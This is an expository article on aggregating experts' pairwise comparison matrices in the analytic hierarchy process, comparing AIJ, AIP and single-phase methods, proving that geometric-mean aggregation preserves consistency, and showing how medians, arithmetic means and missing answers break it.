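# Combining experts' pairwise judgements: when two-phase aggregation gives inconsistent weights, and what single-phase methods change

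## Pairwise comparisons, weights and consistency

Pairwise comparison measures how much several items matter by judging them two at a time. An expert weighing cost, safety and speed answers questions such as "how many times as important is safety as cost?", and an analyst calculates the weights that fit the answers. Organisations often put the same questions to a panel of experts and combine their answers into a single set of weights. Some researchers claim that the usual ways of combining them can give inconsistent results even when every expert is perfectly consistent. Testing that claim requires exact definitions, most of which come from one method, the analytic hierarchy process (AHP).

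Thomas Saaty introduced the AHP in the 1970s. Its users arrange a decision as a hierarchy, with the goal at the top, the criteria below it and the options at the bottom. They compare the criteria in pairs to get a weight for each criterion, then compare the options in pairs under each criterion to get weights for the options. They score each option by multiplying its weight under each criterion by that criterion's weight and adding the results. According to *Strategic equity compensation*, a 2026 paper on paying staff in shares, users before 2000 were mostly in manufacturing, construction and transport, and those in healthcare, IT, energy and environmental management came later. Salehzadeh and Ziaeian (2024) counted 180 papers that apply the AHP or its close variants to human resource management in *Decision making in human resource management*. *An HTA systems decision-support toolbox* describes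 an Italian hospital where medical, technical and administrative staff helped set the weights for assessing health technologies. *How do patients with primary hypertension assess different endpoints of their treatment?* cites a review of healthcare surveys that had between one and 1,300 participants.

One reason to ask experts for ratios between pairs, rather than for the weights directly, is that a pair is easier to think about than a long list, as Brunelli and Fedrizzi (2018) note in *Boundary properties of the inconsistency of pairwise comparisons in group decisions*. Another is that a ratio needs no unit, and many of the things people need to weigh have none. Koczkodaj, Smarzewski and Szybowski (2020), in *On orthogonal projections on the space of consistent pairwise comparisons matrices*, give the examples of "software safety" and "environmental friendliness".

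### The matrix and its weights

The analyst collects one expert's answers in a pairwise comparison matrix, a square table whose entry a_ij is how many times as important item i is as item j. The expert judges each pair once, and the analyst fills in the other half of the table with reciprocals, a_ji = 1/a_ij. This property, called reciprocity, assumes that the expert would give the reciprocal answer if asked to compare the pair in the opposite order. Koczkodaj and colleagues point out that this can fail in a blind wine tasting, where the same taster may prefer x to y and also y to x.

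Take an expert for whom three items matter in the proportions 4:2:1. Her matrix is:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Item 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Item 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

Here a12 = 2, a23 = 2 and a13 = 4, so the direct comparison of items 1 and 3 equals the product of the two comparisons through item 2. A matrix is consistent if this holds for every three items, that is, if a_ik = a_ij × a_jk for all i, j and k.

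A matrix is consistent exactly when there are weights such that a_ij = w_i/w_j for every entry. If the entries are ratios of weights, then (w_i/w_j) × (w_j/w_k) = w_i/w_k, so the matrix is consistent. Conversely, if the matrix is consistent, its first row gives the weights w_1 = 1 and w_j = 1/a_1j. Then w_i/w_j = a_1j/a_1i, which equals a_i1 × a_1j by reciprocity and therefore a_ij by consistency. In the example, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, which is 4:2:1 again. Analysts usually rescale the weights to sum to 1, which here gives 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143.

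Apart from the 1 on the diagonal, the first row holds n − 1 comparisons, and if the expert is consistent, these determine the rest of the matrix. A full set has n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. With six items, that is 15 answers when 5 would be enough. The ten extra answers make inconsistency possible and detectable.

In practice, almost nobody is perfectly consistent. Experts usually answer on Saaty's scale, where 1 means "equally preferable", 3 "weakly more", 5 "strongly more" and 9 "absolutely more". The other whole numbers fall in between, and reciprocals express the opposite preference. Obata and Shiraishi (2026) report in *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* that only 343 of the 24,137,569 possible four-item matrices on this scale are consistent.

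### The same matrix in logarithms

Most arguments about merging experts' judgements are much simpler in logarithms. Let b_ij = log a_ij and y_i = log w_i. Then a_ij = w_i/w_j becomes b_ij = y_i − y_j, reciprocity becomes b_ji = −b_ij, and consistency becomes b_ik = b_ij + b_jk.

With logarithms to base 2, the comparisons 2, 2 and 4 become 1, 1 and 2, and the consistency check is 1 + 1 = 2. The weights 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.

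A reciprocal matrix for three items is determined by the three logarithms b12, b23 and b13, so it can be treated as a point in three-dimensional space. The consistent matrices are the points with b13 = b12 + b23, which form a plane through the origin. For n items, *Efficient tensor bases for pairwise comparisons* (2026) gives the space of reciprocal matrices, in logarithmic form, n(n − 1)/2 dimensions, and Koczkodaj and colleagues prove that the consistent ones form a linear subspace of dimension n − 1. This means that adding two consistent matrices entry by entry, or multiplying one by any number, gives another consistent matrix. For the original ratios, this corresponds to multiplying two matrices entry by entry, or raising every entry of one matrix to the same power.

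### Getting weights from an inconsistent matrix

Suppose the expert still answers a12 = 2 and a23 = 2 but now gives a13 = 8. No weights reproduce all three answers, so the analyst must choose weights that come close. The literature offers well over a dozen ways to do this, two of which dominate.

The row geometric mean makes each item's weight proportional to the geometric mean of its row:

w_i ∝ (a_i1 × a_i2 × … × a_in)^(1/n)

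The row products here are 16, 1 and 1/16. Their cube roots are 2.520, 1 and 0.397, and rescaling gives weights of 0.643, 0.255 and 0.101. In logarithms, the method averages each row, and these averages y_i minimise the sum of squared gaps between the differences y_i − y_j and the b_ij. The expert's answers are 1, 1 and 3 in base-2 logarithms, so they miss consistency by 1, because the first two sum to 2 rather than 3. The fitted values are 4/3, 4/3 and 8/3, so the method spreads the inconsistency evenly by changing each answer by 1/3.

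Saaty's own proposal is the eigenvector method. Saaty (1999), in *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, starts from the consistent case. Multiply a consistent matrix A by its own weights, and row i gives the sum of (w_i/w_j) × w_j over all n items, which is n × w_i. So A**w** = n**w**. For an inconsistent matrix Saaty keeps the form of the equation and lets the number change:

A**w** = λ**w**

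where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A and **w**, the principal right eigenvector, supplies the weights. Each item's weight is then proportional to the sum of its comparisons, with the comparison against a heavy item counting for more.

The eigenvector method and the row geometric mean both return the exact weights when the matrix is consistent, and for three items they agree even when it is inconsistent. With four or more items they can differ, even on which item ranks first. Bozóki and Csató (2026), in *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*, discuss a five-item matrix whose first two rows are (1, 1, 3, 9, 9) and (1, 1, 5, 8, 5). With the five weights scaled to sum to 100, the eigenvector method ranks item 2 first, with a weight of 39.0 against 36.6 for item 1. The row geometric mean ranks item 1 first, with 38.7 against 37.3, because the product of its row is 243 and that of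 item 2's row is 200.

The problem is partly that the eigenvector method's ranking can depend on which way the question is asked. If the analyst asks how many times *less* important each item is, every entry becomes its reciprocal. The row geometric mean then gives the reciprocal weights and keeps the items in the same order. The eigenvector method may change the order, and in this matrix it switches to item 1. Bozóki and Csató note that the row geometric mean has stronger support from axioms, while AHP practice mainly uses Saaty's eigenvector method. The choice of method also matters when there are several experts.

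### The consistency index and the 0.1 limit

The eigenvalue λ doubles as a measure of inconsistency. It equals n when the matrix is consistent and exceeds n otherwise, so Saaty defined the consistency index as

CI = (λ − n)/(n − 1)

For three items there is a formula for λ. Let t = a13/(a12 × a23), the factor by which the direct comparison departs from the one that the other two imply. Then

λ = 1 + t^(1/3) + t^(−1/3)

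The three terms reflect this even spreading. In each row, the diagonal entry fits exactly, one comparison is too high by a factor of t^(1/3), and one is too low by the same factor. With answers of 2, 2 and 8, t = 8/4 = 2, so λ = 1 + 1.260 + 0.794 = 3.054 and CI = 0.054/2 = 0.027.

To judge whether a CI of 0.027 is large, Saaty generated random matrices on the 1–9 scale and averaged their CI for each size. This average is the random index, and dividing a matrix's CI by it gives the consistency ratio, CR. The random index for three items is 0.58 in the table that Obata and Shiraishi reproduce, so the example's CR is 0.027/0.58 = 0.046. *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (2015) explains that Saaty's limit is 0.1, so a matrix passes if its inconsistency is below 10% of that of a random one, as it is in the example. If the expert had called items 1 and 3 equal,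 t would be 1/4 and CR would be 0.19, and the matrix would fail. Rutka and Smarzewski (2026), in *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties*, repeat the usual advice that the expert should repair such a matrix or the analyst should leave it out.

The limit of 0.1 is a convention, which Saaty first applied to CI and later to CR. Obata and Shiraishi observe that it had no theoretical basis and may not represent the same degree of inconsistency at every matrix size. For example, with three items, CR exceeds 0.1 once the direct comparison differs from the implied one by a factor of about 2.8. With six items, if an expert calls every pair equal except that item 1 is six times as important as item 6, that comparison differs by a factor of six from the one implied through any third item. Yet *On Axiomatization of Inconsistency Indicators for Pairwise Comparisons* (2013)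 calculates a CI of only 0.081 for this case, which gives a CR of about 0.07. The same paper shows that an error of any size can pass in this way if the matrix is large enough. A CR below 0.1 is therefore weak evidence that each individual answer is sound, and the evidence gets weaker as the number of items grows.

### Consistent, accurate, in agreement

Even a CR of zero does not prove that the weights are right. An expert who answers "equal" to every question is perfectly consistent but may know nothing. I think Brunelli and Fedrizzi's view of how consistency relates to understanding is sensible if it is read in one direction only: contradictions suggest that an expert has a poor grasp of the problem, but their absence does not show a good one.

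Honest, careful answers can also be consistent but wrong. In *New results on inconsistency indices*, Grzybowski (2015) imagines a decision maker whose true weights for four items are 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. The true ratios include 7/6 and 7/4, which are not on Saaty's scale, so the decision maker rounds each ratio to the nearest value on the scale. The rounded matrix happens to be perfectly consistent, and every reasonable method derives the weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6 from it. The average relative error in the weights is 10.9%, and the first two items are now weighted equally.

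Weights can even become more accurate as inconsistency rises. In another of Grzybowski's examples, adding a third wrong answer to two others raises CI from 0.017 to 0.058, but the new error happens to offset the earlier ones, and the average relative error of the row geometric mean falls from 19.2% to 10.2%. In his simulations, CI and the error in the weights rose together in every run when a single error grew. When he added errors of equal size one after another, the average rank correlation between CI and the relative error of the row geometric mean was only 0.30 for four items, and 0.61 for seven. CI therefore gives some information about accuracy, but not much when the matrix is small and several answers are wrong.

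CI and CR also concern one matrix at a time, so they cannot measure whether two people agree. Suppose a second expert joins the one with weights 4:2:1, and his weights are 2:4:1. His comparisons are a12 = 1/2, a23 = 4 and a13 = 2, and since 1/2 × 4 = 2, his CR is zero, as hers is. But she holds that item 1 is twice as important as item 2, and he holds the reverse. Each matrix is consistent with itself, but the two are not compatible, meaning that they do not agree with each other. Two experts can also agree completely and both be inconsistent, as when both answer 2, 2 and 8. Saaty likewise treats compatibility as a separate test for when two judges arrive at different scales for the same problem.

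To get one set of weights from the two experts who disagree, an analyst can merge their matrices and then derive weights, or derive each expert's weights and then merge those.

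## Two orders of merging, and three meanings of "inconsistent weights"

Merging the matrices first is called aggregation of individual judgements (AIJ). Deriving each expert's weights first and then merging them is called aggregation of individual priorities (AIP), because much of the literature calls weights "priorities". Both are two-phase methods because merging and deriving weights are separate steps.

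### AIJ and AIP step by step

In AIJ, the analyst takes one pair of items at a time, averages the experts' answers for that pair and enters the average in a new table, the group matrix. The analyst then derives weights from the group matrix as if one person had filled it in. The average is normally a geometric mean. *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* (2023) gives the general form, in which expert q has influence r_q:

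g_ij = a_ij(1)^r_1 × a_ij(2)^r_2 × … × a_ij(k)^r_k

Here a_ij(q) is expert q's answer, g_ij is the entry in the group matrix, and the influences normally sum to 1. With two equally influential experts, g_ij is the square root of the product of their answers. Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, report that Saaty suggested setting unequal influences by running a separate AHP exercise on the experts' expertise, experience and past performance. They add that somebody then has to supply the judgements for that exercise, and that giving the experts equal influence is one way to avoid this problem.

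The geometric mean is used because it preserves reciprocity. When comparing items 1 and 2, the two experts with weights 4:2:1 and 2:4:1 answer 2 and 1/2. The arithmetic mean of these answers is 1.25, but the arithmetic mean of the opposite entries, 1/2 and 2, is also 1.25, so each item would be 1.25 times as important as the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions. Bozóki and Csató cite a stronger result, which János Aczél and Saaty published in 1983. Among all averages that transform the numbers, take their arithmetic mean and reverse the transformation, only the geometric mean preserves reciprocity and also doubles the merged answer when every expert doubles theirs.

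In AIP, the analyst derives weights from each expert's matrix and averages them item by item. Here practice is divided. The arithmetic mean is common, partly because the averaged weights still sum to 1. The geometric mean needs rescaling afterwards. For the two experts, with equal influence and the row geometric mean, the results are:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her weights | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
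| His weights | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.143 |
| AIJ | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.150 |
| AIP, geometric mean | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.150 |
| AIP, arithmetic mean | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.143 |

Mohammadi, Tamburri and Rezaei (2023), in *Unveiling and unraveling aggregation and dispersion fallacies in group MCDM*, argue that analysts should stop using the arithmetic mean to merge experts' weights. They point out that a weight of 0.286 means nothing alone, and only its ratio to the other weights carries information. Analysts should therefore average the logarithm of each ratio, which gives the rescaled geometric mean. This seems right for experts who gave their answers as ratios. The arithmetic mean is well established, though. Mohammadi and colleagues note that a 2011 review of the AHP mentioned no other method for merging weights.

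### One group or several individuals

In the journal version of *Aggregating individual judgments and priorities with the analytic hierarchy process* (1998), Forman and Peniwati recommend AIJ for a group that acts as a unit and AIP for one whose members act as separate individuals. *AIJ and AIP*, a help page for the commercial AHP software Comparion, has an example of each kind of group. Department heads who meet to set company policy are a unit, while taxpayers, welfare recipients, welfare providers and politicians with stakes in welfare reform are separate individuals, who may have different lists of objectives.

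The 1996 version gives the fuller reasoning. When members give up their own preferences for the good of the organisation, the group "becomes a new 'individual' and behaves like one". Its merged answers must then be reciprocal, as one person's are, which leads to the geometric mean. Nobody calculates the members' own weights, so nobody can object that the group's weights differ from them. When members keep their own values, their weights matter, and the group should follow the Pareto principle by preferring one option to another whenever every member does.

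AIJ can break that principle. In Forman and Peniwati's example, three people compare options A1 and A2 under three equally important criteria. Under the first criterion, two people prefer A2 by 2 to 1 and the third prefers A1 by 99 to 1. The geometric mean of their judgements is (1/2 × 1/2 × 99)^(1/3) = 2.91, which favours A1. The second criterion has the same pattern, but a different person is the outlier. Under the third criterion, everyone prefers A2 by 9 to 1. If the second outlier also says 99 to 1, A1 scores 0.26 out of 1 for one person and 0.47 for each of the others, so all three prefer A2. But the merged judgements give A1 a score of 0.53, which ranks it above A2.

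Forman and Peniwati answer that this is no fault if the group really is a unit. Van Den Honert and Lootsma (1997), in *Group preference aggregation in the multiplicative AHP*, likewise attribute such violations to how the analyst models the group's decision process, rather than to geometric averaging as such. The "unit" reply is a bit too convenient, however, because the three people gave separate answers and any of them can work out what those answers imply. A committee that announces A1 when each member's own answers favour A2 will have to explain the discrepancy, whatever kind of group it considers itself to be.

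The criterion is also hard to apply to a panel of experts. Forman and Peniwati report Saaty's advice to use AIP for experts and AIJ for beginners. But they also recommend AIJ for people who pool their judgements to get more accurate comparisons, which is why many organisations assemble expert panels. *A clustering approach for pairwise comparison matrices* (2024) instead cites a performance comparison by Ossadnik and colleagues, which favoured AIP because it met the most evaluation criteria. It adds that AIP is sensitive to extreme opinions, although the 99-to-1 answers above show that AIJ is too.

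### The one-phase claim

A group of researchers in Kyiv objects to both AIJ and AIP for a different reason. Their short conference paper *A Method with Feedback for Aggregation of Group Incomplete Pair-Wise Comparisons* (2016) says the disadvantage of the methods Forman and Peniwati describe is that "they do not allow to organise feedback with experts". It proposes a "one-phase" method, which derives weights from many minimal sets of comparisons and averages them. In a longer paper with the same title, Tsyganok, Kadenko and colleagues (2017) write that, unlike AIJ and AIP, theirs is "a one-phase method", and that this allows "step-by-step" improvement of both consistency and compatibility. Kadenko, Tsyganok and colleagues (2021) repeat the sentence almost word for word in *An update on combinatorial method for aggregation of expert judgments in AHP*.

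*Homogeneity and Choice Aggregation in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (von Solms, 2009) measures compatibility with Saaty's compatibility index. The index is the average of the products formed by multiplying each entry a_ij of one matrix by the entry b_ji of the other. Identical consistent matrices score 1, and the usual target is at most 1.10. The experts with weights 4:2:1 and 2:4:1 score 1.36. In von Solms's extreme case, two perfectly consistent judges give exactly opposite answers to every question and score 5.82.

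Real panels often miss the target as well. Von Solms had 18 managers from one company compare five environmental risk criteria, and 17 of their matrices scored above 1.10 against the group matrix. Whether that calls for improvement depends on why the managers disagree. Tsyganok and colleagues assume a "ground truth", a set of real ratios that all the experts are trying to estimate, so disagreement means that at least one expert is wrong. That assumption would not suit the taxpayers and welfare recipients, who may disagree because they want different things.

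The Kyiv papers give no argument for linking the possibility of feedback to the number of phases. An analyst using AIJ has every expert's matrix and a group result to compare it with, so it is not obvious why she could not find the answer furthest from the group's and ask about it. Kadenko and colleagues add that CR and CI "do not provide any clues for consistency improvement", whereas their own agreement index helps to identify which expert should change which answer, and in what direction, but this is an argument for a better index rather than for fewer phases. In conference slides that share the 2021 paper's title, Kadenko and Tsyganok (2020) credit the step-by-step feedback to the index and do not mention phases.

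It is also unclear what counts as a phase. Tsyganok and colleagues first derive many sets of weights and then average them, and they call the averaging "the next phase" of the solution.

The missing link would be a stronger claim, that merging itself can make AIJ and AIP give inconsistent weights even when every expert is perfectly consistent. If so, checking and correcting the experts one at a time would not be enough, and there would be a good reason to avoid separate phases. This claim needs testing, but the first difficulty is that "inconsistent weights" can mean three different things.

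### What could be inconsistent

The ratios of a single set of weights are always consistent with one another, so "inconsistent weights" cannot be meant literally. The phrase could mean any of three things.

"Inconsistent weights" could refer to inconsistency in the group matrix. If the merged answers were 2, 2 and 8, no weights the analyst derived could reproduce all three. This can happen only in AIJ, because AIP never forms a group matrix.

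"Inconsistent weights" could also mean that AIJ and AIP give different weights from the same answers, even if each set of weights is fine by itself. The difference is small in the table above, where item 1 gets 0.425 under AIJ and 0.429 under AIP with the arithmetic mean. This need not be a problem for Forman and Peniwati, who intend the two methods for different kinds of group. It is more of a problem for anyone who believes in a ground truth, because at most one of the two sets of weights can be exactly right.

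Most seriously, the group's weights can contradict something on which all the experts' own weights agree, as when A1 beat A2. Csató (2017), in *Eigenvector Method and rank reversal in group decision making revisited*, states this formally for experts who each compare the same items in a single matrix. Under his condition of "aggregation invariance", if every expert's weights place item i at least as high as item j, the weights from the group matrix must do so too, and must place i strictly higher if any expert's weights do. "Group-coherence for choice" requires this only when i is at the top of every expert's ranking.

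Even specialists describe group coherence for choice in different ways. Bozóki and Csató describe it as the requirement that AIJ and AIP always give the highest weight to the same item. Read literally, this includes panels whose members disagree about which item is best, so it partly requires the two methods to match. Csató's 2017 definition applies only when the experts already agree on the best item.

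One of these complaints can apply where another does not. Every matrix in Forman and Peniwati's example compares just two options, and inconsistency requires at least three. So every individual and group matrix is consistent, yet the group still reverses a unanimous preference. Conversely, the small gap between 0.425 and 0.429 does not overturn anything the two experts agree on. A proof that the group matrix is always consistent would therefore address only one of the three complaints.

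### The argument as premises

With the meanings separated, the case against two-phase methods can take this form:

1. Consistency checks before merging test each expert separately.
2. Merging can create a conflict that no single expert's answers contained.
3. A later step hides the conflict, because it produces weights, and weights always fit together.
4. Deriving one set of weights from all the experts' answers together prevents the conflict.

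The first three premises describe the problem, and the fourth describes the solution. The third fits AIJ best, because AIJ derives the weights last. In AIP the last step is merging, which could hide only disagreement between the experts' weights.

The fourth premise has some appeal, because single-phase methods can derive weights in some cases where AIP cannot. Tsyganok and colleagues imagine three experts and four items. One expert compares only items 1 and 2, another only items 2 and 3, and the last only items 3 and 4. No expert has given enough answers to fix four weights, so AIP has no complete sets of individual weights to average, but the three answers together are just enough. *Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values* (2026) makes the same point with a different method, which puts all the experts' comparisons into one list of observations before deriving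 any weights. However, handling missing answers does not show that a method prevents conflict. Because a single-phase method produces only one set of weights, it could hide a conflict without removing it, so its supporters have to show that the conflict has gone.

Each premise needs its own test. The second, that merging can create a conflict, matters most, because without such a conflict there would be nothing to hide or prevent. The most direct test is to merge the matrices of experts who are each perfectly consistent and check whether the group matrix is consistent too.

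## How perfectly consistent experts can produce an inconsistent group matrix

If every expert is perfectly consistent and answers every question, and the analyst merges their judgements using the geometric mean with one fixed influence per expert, the group matrix is always perfectly consistent. The second premise, that merging can create a conflict, is therefore false for the standard form of AIJ. It holds for medians and arithmetic means, and for geometric means if some answers are missing or an expert's influence varies from pair to pair.

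### Why the geometric mean works

Suppose m experts have complete, consistent matrices, and expert q has the same influence r_q on every comparison. For any items i, j and k, multiply two entries of the group matrix and collect the factors by expert:

g_ij × g_jk = (a_ij(1) × a_jk(1))^r_1 × … × (a_ij(m) × a_jk(m))^r_m

= a_ik(1)^r_1 × … × a_ik(m)^r_m = g_ik

The second line follows because each expert is consistent, so a_ij(q) × a_jk(q) = a_ik(q).

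In base-2 logarithms, the consistent three-item matrices form the plane b13 = b12 + b23. If each matrix is written as the point (b12, b23, b13), the expert with weights 4:2:1 is at (1, 1, 2) and the expert with weights 2:4:1 is at (−1, 2, 1). With equal influence, their group matrix is the midpoint, (0, 1.5, 1.5), which is also in the plane. The same holds for any number of items and experts, because the consistent matrices form a linear subspace, and a linear subspace contains every weighted average of its points.

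The proof holds even if the experts disagree about everything. If two consistent experts give opposite answers to every question, their group matrix is all ones, which is consistent. The group matrix can also be consistent when the experts are not. In an example from Brunelli and Fedrizzi, one expert judges item 2 nine times as important as item 1, item 3 nine times as important as item 2, and item 1 nine times as important as item 3. A second expert gives the reverse of each answer, and their group matrix is again all ones. Brunelli and Fedrizzi conclude that checking the group matrix cannot replace checking the experts' individual judgements.

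### Why other formulas fail

The 1983 result by Aczél and Saaty explains why the AHP uses the geometric mean, but its conditions do not mention consistency. There are four:

- Separability: the rule applies the same function to each expert's answer, then combines the results with an operation in which every answer counts. (Technically, the operation is continuous, associative and cancellative.)
- Unanimity: if all the experts give the same answer, that is the group's answer.
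- Homogeneity: if every expert's answer becomes u times as large, so does the group's.
- Reciprocity: if every expert's answer becomes its reciprocal, so does the group's.

Only the geometric mean and the "root-mean-powers" satisfy the first three conditions. A root-mean-power raises each answer to some power, averages the results and takes the corresponding root. The arithmetic mean is the root-mean-power with power 1. Requiring reciprocity for even one set of answers that are not all equal rules out every root-mean-power, leaving only the geometric mean. Aczél and Claudi Alsina extended the result in 1986 to experts with unequal influence, and again only the geometric mean remained, now with a fixed exponent for each expert.

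Dijkstra (2011), in *On the extraction of weights from pairwise comparison matrices*, reaches the same formula from consistency itself. Let σ(x, y) be the merged answer when one expert answers x and another answers y, and suppose the analyst uses the same σ for every entry. Let the experts' answers be x1 and y1 for one pair, and x2 and y2 for the next pair in the chain. Consistent experts must then answer x1x2 and y1y2 for the pair that closes the triangle, so the group matrix is consistent only if

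σ(x1, y1) × σ(x2, y2) = σ(x1x2, y1y2)

The experts could have given any positive numbers for the first two pairs, so the equation must hold for all positive values. Taking logarithms turns it into Cauchy's functional equation, in which merging two sums gives the same result as adding the two merged answers. If σ is continuous at even one point, the only solutions are linear in the logarithms, so σ(x, y) = x^θ1 × y^θ2. Unanimity makes the exponents sum to 1. If the merged answer must also lie between the two experts' answers, neither exponent can be negative.

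The converse of the two-line proof also holds. A single formula applied entry by entry gives a consistent group matrix for every panel of consistent experts only if it is a geometric mean with fixed exponents. Any other formula fails for at least one panel, though it can work for some, such as when all the experts agree. Dijkstra concedes that the consistency requirement is more contentious than his others, but says arguments against it are hard to find.

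### The median

The median has an obvious attraction, because one extreme answer cannot drag it far. When Forman and Peniwati merged answers of 1/2, 1/2 and 99, the geometric mean was 2.91, but the median is 1/2. With an odd number of experts, the median also satisfies three of Aczél and Saaty's four conditions: unanimity, homogeneity and reciprocity. It fails separability, because changing one expert's answer often has no effect on it. (With an even number, the usual practice of taking the arithmetic mean of the two middle answers breaks reciprocity as well.)

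Suppose three perfectly consistent experts hold weights of 8:1:1, 8:8:1 and 1:1:1:

| | a12 | a23 | a13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with 8:1:1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Expert with 8:8:1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Expert with 1:1:1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Geometric mean | 2 | 2 | 4 |

According to the medians, items 1 and 2 are equally important, and so are items 2 and 3, but item 1 is eight times as important as item 3. Here t = 8, so λ = 1 + 2 + 1/2 = 3.5 and CI = 0.25. With the random index of 0.58, CR is 0.43, more than four times the usual limit. Dijkstra gives a random index of 0.52 for three items, which would make CR 0.48. If the experts disagreed less, with every 8 in their weights replaced by a 3, CR would be 0.12, still above the limit.

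This example also supports the third premise, that deriving weights hides the conflict. The row geometric mean gives weights of 4:2:1 for the medians, and the same weights for the geometric means of the answers, which are 2, 2 and 4. These weights reproduce every entry of the group matrix built from geometric means, but miss every entry of the one built from medians by a factor of two. Someone who saw only the weights could not tell which matrix they came from.

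### The arithmetic mean

Two experts with weights of 4:2:1 and 1:2:4 have exactly opposite views, so a fair compromise would treat the three items equally, as the geometric mean does. The arithmetic mean makes items 1 and 3 each 2.125 times as important as the other, which breaks reciprocity, as it did for the experts with weights of 4:2:1 and 2:4:1.

An analyst could restore reciprocity by averaging only the entries above the diagonal and filling in the rest with reciprocals. The entries would then be a12 = 1.25, a23 = 1.25 and a13 = 2.125. Consistency would require a13 to be 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56, so the matrix is inconsistent, although CR is only 0.009. The weights are 0.446, 0.322 and 0.232, which put item 1 first. If the analyst had averaged the entries below the diagonal instead, item 3 would have come first with 0.446. The low CR does not reveal that the top item depends on which half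 of the matrix the analyst averages.

CR does sometimes detect the inconsistency. Two experts with weights of 9:1:1 and 9:9:1 agree that item 1 is nine times as important as item 3. Averaging their entries above the diagonal gives a12 = 5, a23 = 5 and a13 = 9. The first two entries imply that item 1 is 25 times as important as item 3, and CR is 0.101, just over the limit of 0.1. The geometric means are 3, 3 and 9, which are consistent because 3 × 3 = 9.

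*On consistency of the weighted arithmetical mean complex judgement matrix* (2007) describes the weighted arithmetic mean as the most common way of merging experts' opinions, which is surprising because the AHP literature firmly recommends the geometric mean. The paper acknowledges that merging perfectly consistent matrices this way may produce an inconsistent one, and sets an upper bound on the inconsistency. It also introduces a compatibility index for the experts' matrices. If every expert's value is below the threshold for acceptable consistency, the merged matrix has acceptable consistency too.

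That result is plausible because the arithmetic and geometric means are almost equal when answers are close. For answers of 2 and 2.5, they are 2.25 and 2.24. For 0.1 and 9.9, Forman and Peniwati calculate an arithmetic mean of 5 and a geometric mean of 0.995. The arithmetic mean is therefore tolerable for a panel that already agrees, but such a panel hardly needs a special rule for merging answers, and the geometric mean is just as easy to calculate.

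### Missing answers and varying influence

The geometric mean can also produce an inconsistent group matrix if an expert skips some of the questions. Suppose one expert weights three items 4:2:1 and answers every question, while another answers only a12 = 1. The second expert can't be inconsistent with only one answer. Taking the geometric mean of the available answers for each pair gives a12 = √2, a23 = 2 and a13 = 4. The group matrix is inconsistent because the first two values imply that a13 is about 2.83.

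The two-line proof fails here because it requires each expert's exponent to be the same for all three comparisons. The second expert has an influence of 1/2 on a12 and none on a23 or a13. This moves a12 towards 1 but leaves the other two entries unchanged, so the group matrix is no longer consistent.

In this example CR is only 0.012, which is too small to worry about. But if the second expert's one answer were 1/9 instead of 1, a12 would become 0.47 and CR would rise to 0.20. The size of the conflict depends on how much the experts disagree. If the second expert had answered 2, as the first did, there would be no conflict, whatever their influence.

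Missing answers do not always make the group matrix inconsistent. When three experts each supply one link in a chain of four items, as in the example from Tsyganok and colleagues, only one route connects any two items, so the answers cannot conflict. Sometimes the analyst can also fill the gaps before merging. Suppose the second expert answers a12 = 1 and a23 = 1 but skips a13. Merging only the given answers produces √2, √2 and 4, which are inconsistent. But consistency implies that this expert's missing answer is 1, and including it produces √2, √2 and 2, which are consistent. If the expert has answered only a12, the analyst cannot fill the gaps this way, because that answer gives no information about item 3.

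This matters for the one-phase claim because Tsyganok and colleagues designed their method for both complete and incomplete matrices. Their case against AIJ is much stronger for incomplete matrices, where merging can create a conflict.

An analyst can cause the same conflict by deliberately giving experts more influence on the comparisons they know best. If two experts with weights of 9:3:1 and 1:3:9 have equal influence throughout, every merged entry is 1. Now suppose the first expert knows items 1 and 2 best and decides that comparison alone, while both count equally on the others. Then a12 = 3, but a23 and a13 are still 1, and CR is 0.12. Matching influence to expertise is reasonable, but doing it pair by pair removes the guarantee that the merged matrix will be consistent.

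### The same problem in voting

The median's failure is a version of a problem in the theory of voting. With an odd number of experts, the median answer is at least x exactly when a majority of the experts answer at least x. Taking medians is therefore the same as holding a majority vote on every proposition of the form "item i is at least x times as important as item j". The vote on whether the items are equal shows the conflict most simply:

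| | Items 1 and 2 equal? | Items 2 and 3 equal? | Items 1 and 3 equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with 8:1:1 | No | Yes | No |
| Expert with 8:8:1 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert with 1:1:1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Legal scholars call this pattern the doctrinal paradox. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, in which three judges must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge accepts only that the contract was valid, another accepts only that there was a breach, and the third accepts both. A majority accepts each premise, but only one judge considers the defendant liable. The judges' answers match the experts', apart from the order of the rows.

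Medians can also produce a cycle like the one in Condorcet's 18th-century voting paradox. In that paradox, three voters rank three options 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, so majorities prefer option 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Experts with weights of 4:2:1, 1:4:2 and 2:1:4 rank three items in the same three orders. Their median answers make item 1 twice as important as item 2, item 2 twice as important as item 3, and item 3 twice as important as item 1. The CR is again 0.43, and the row geometric mean gives the three items equal weights.

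*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) explains that majority voting can produce inconsistent group judgements when the agenda includes three or more propositions that cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection of them could be. "Items 1 and 2 are equal", "items 2 and 3 are equal" and "items 1 and 3 are not equal" are such a set, so this can happen to any panel that compares three items by majority vote.

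The problem is not peculiar to majorities. List and Pettit consider any rule that turns individual sets of yes-or-no judgements into a collective set, where the propositions include at least P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". They impose three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of rational individual sets.
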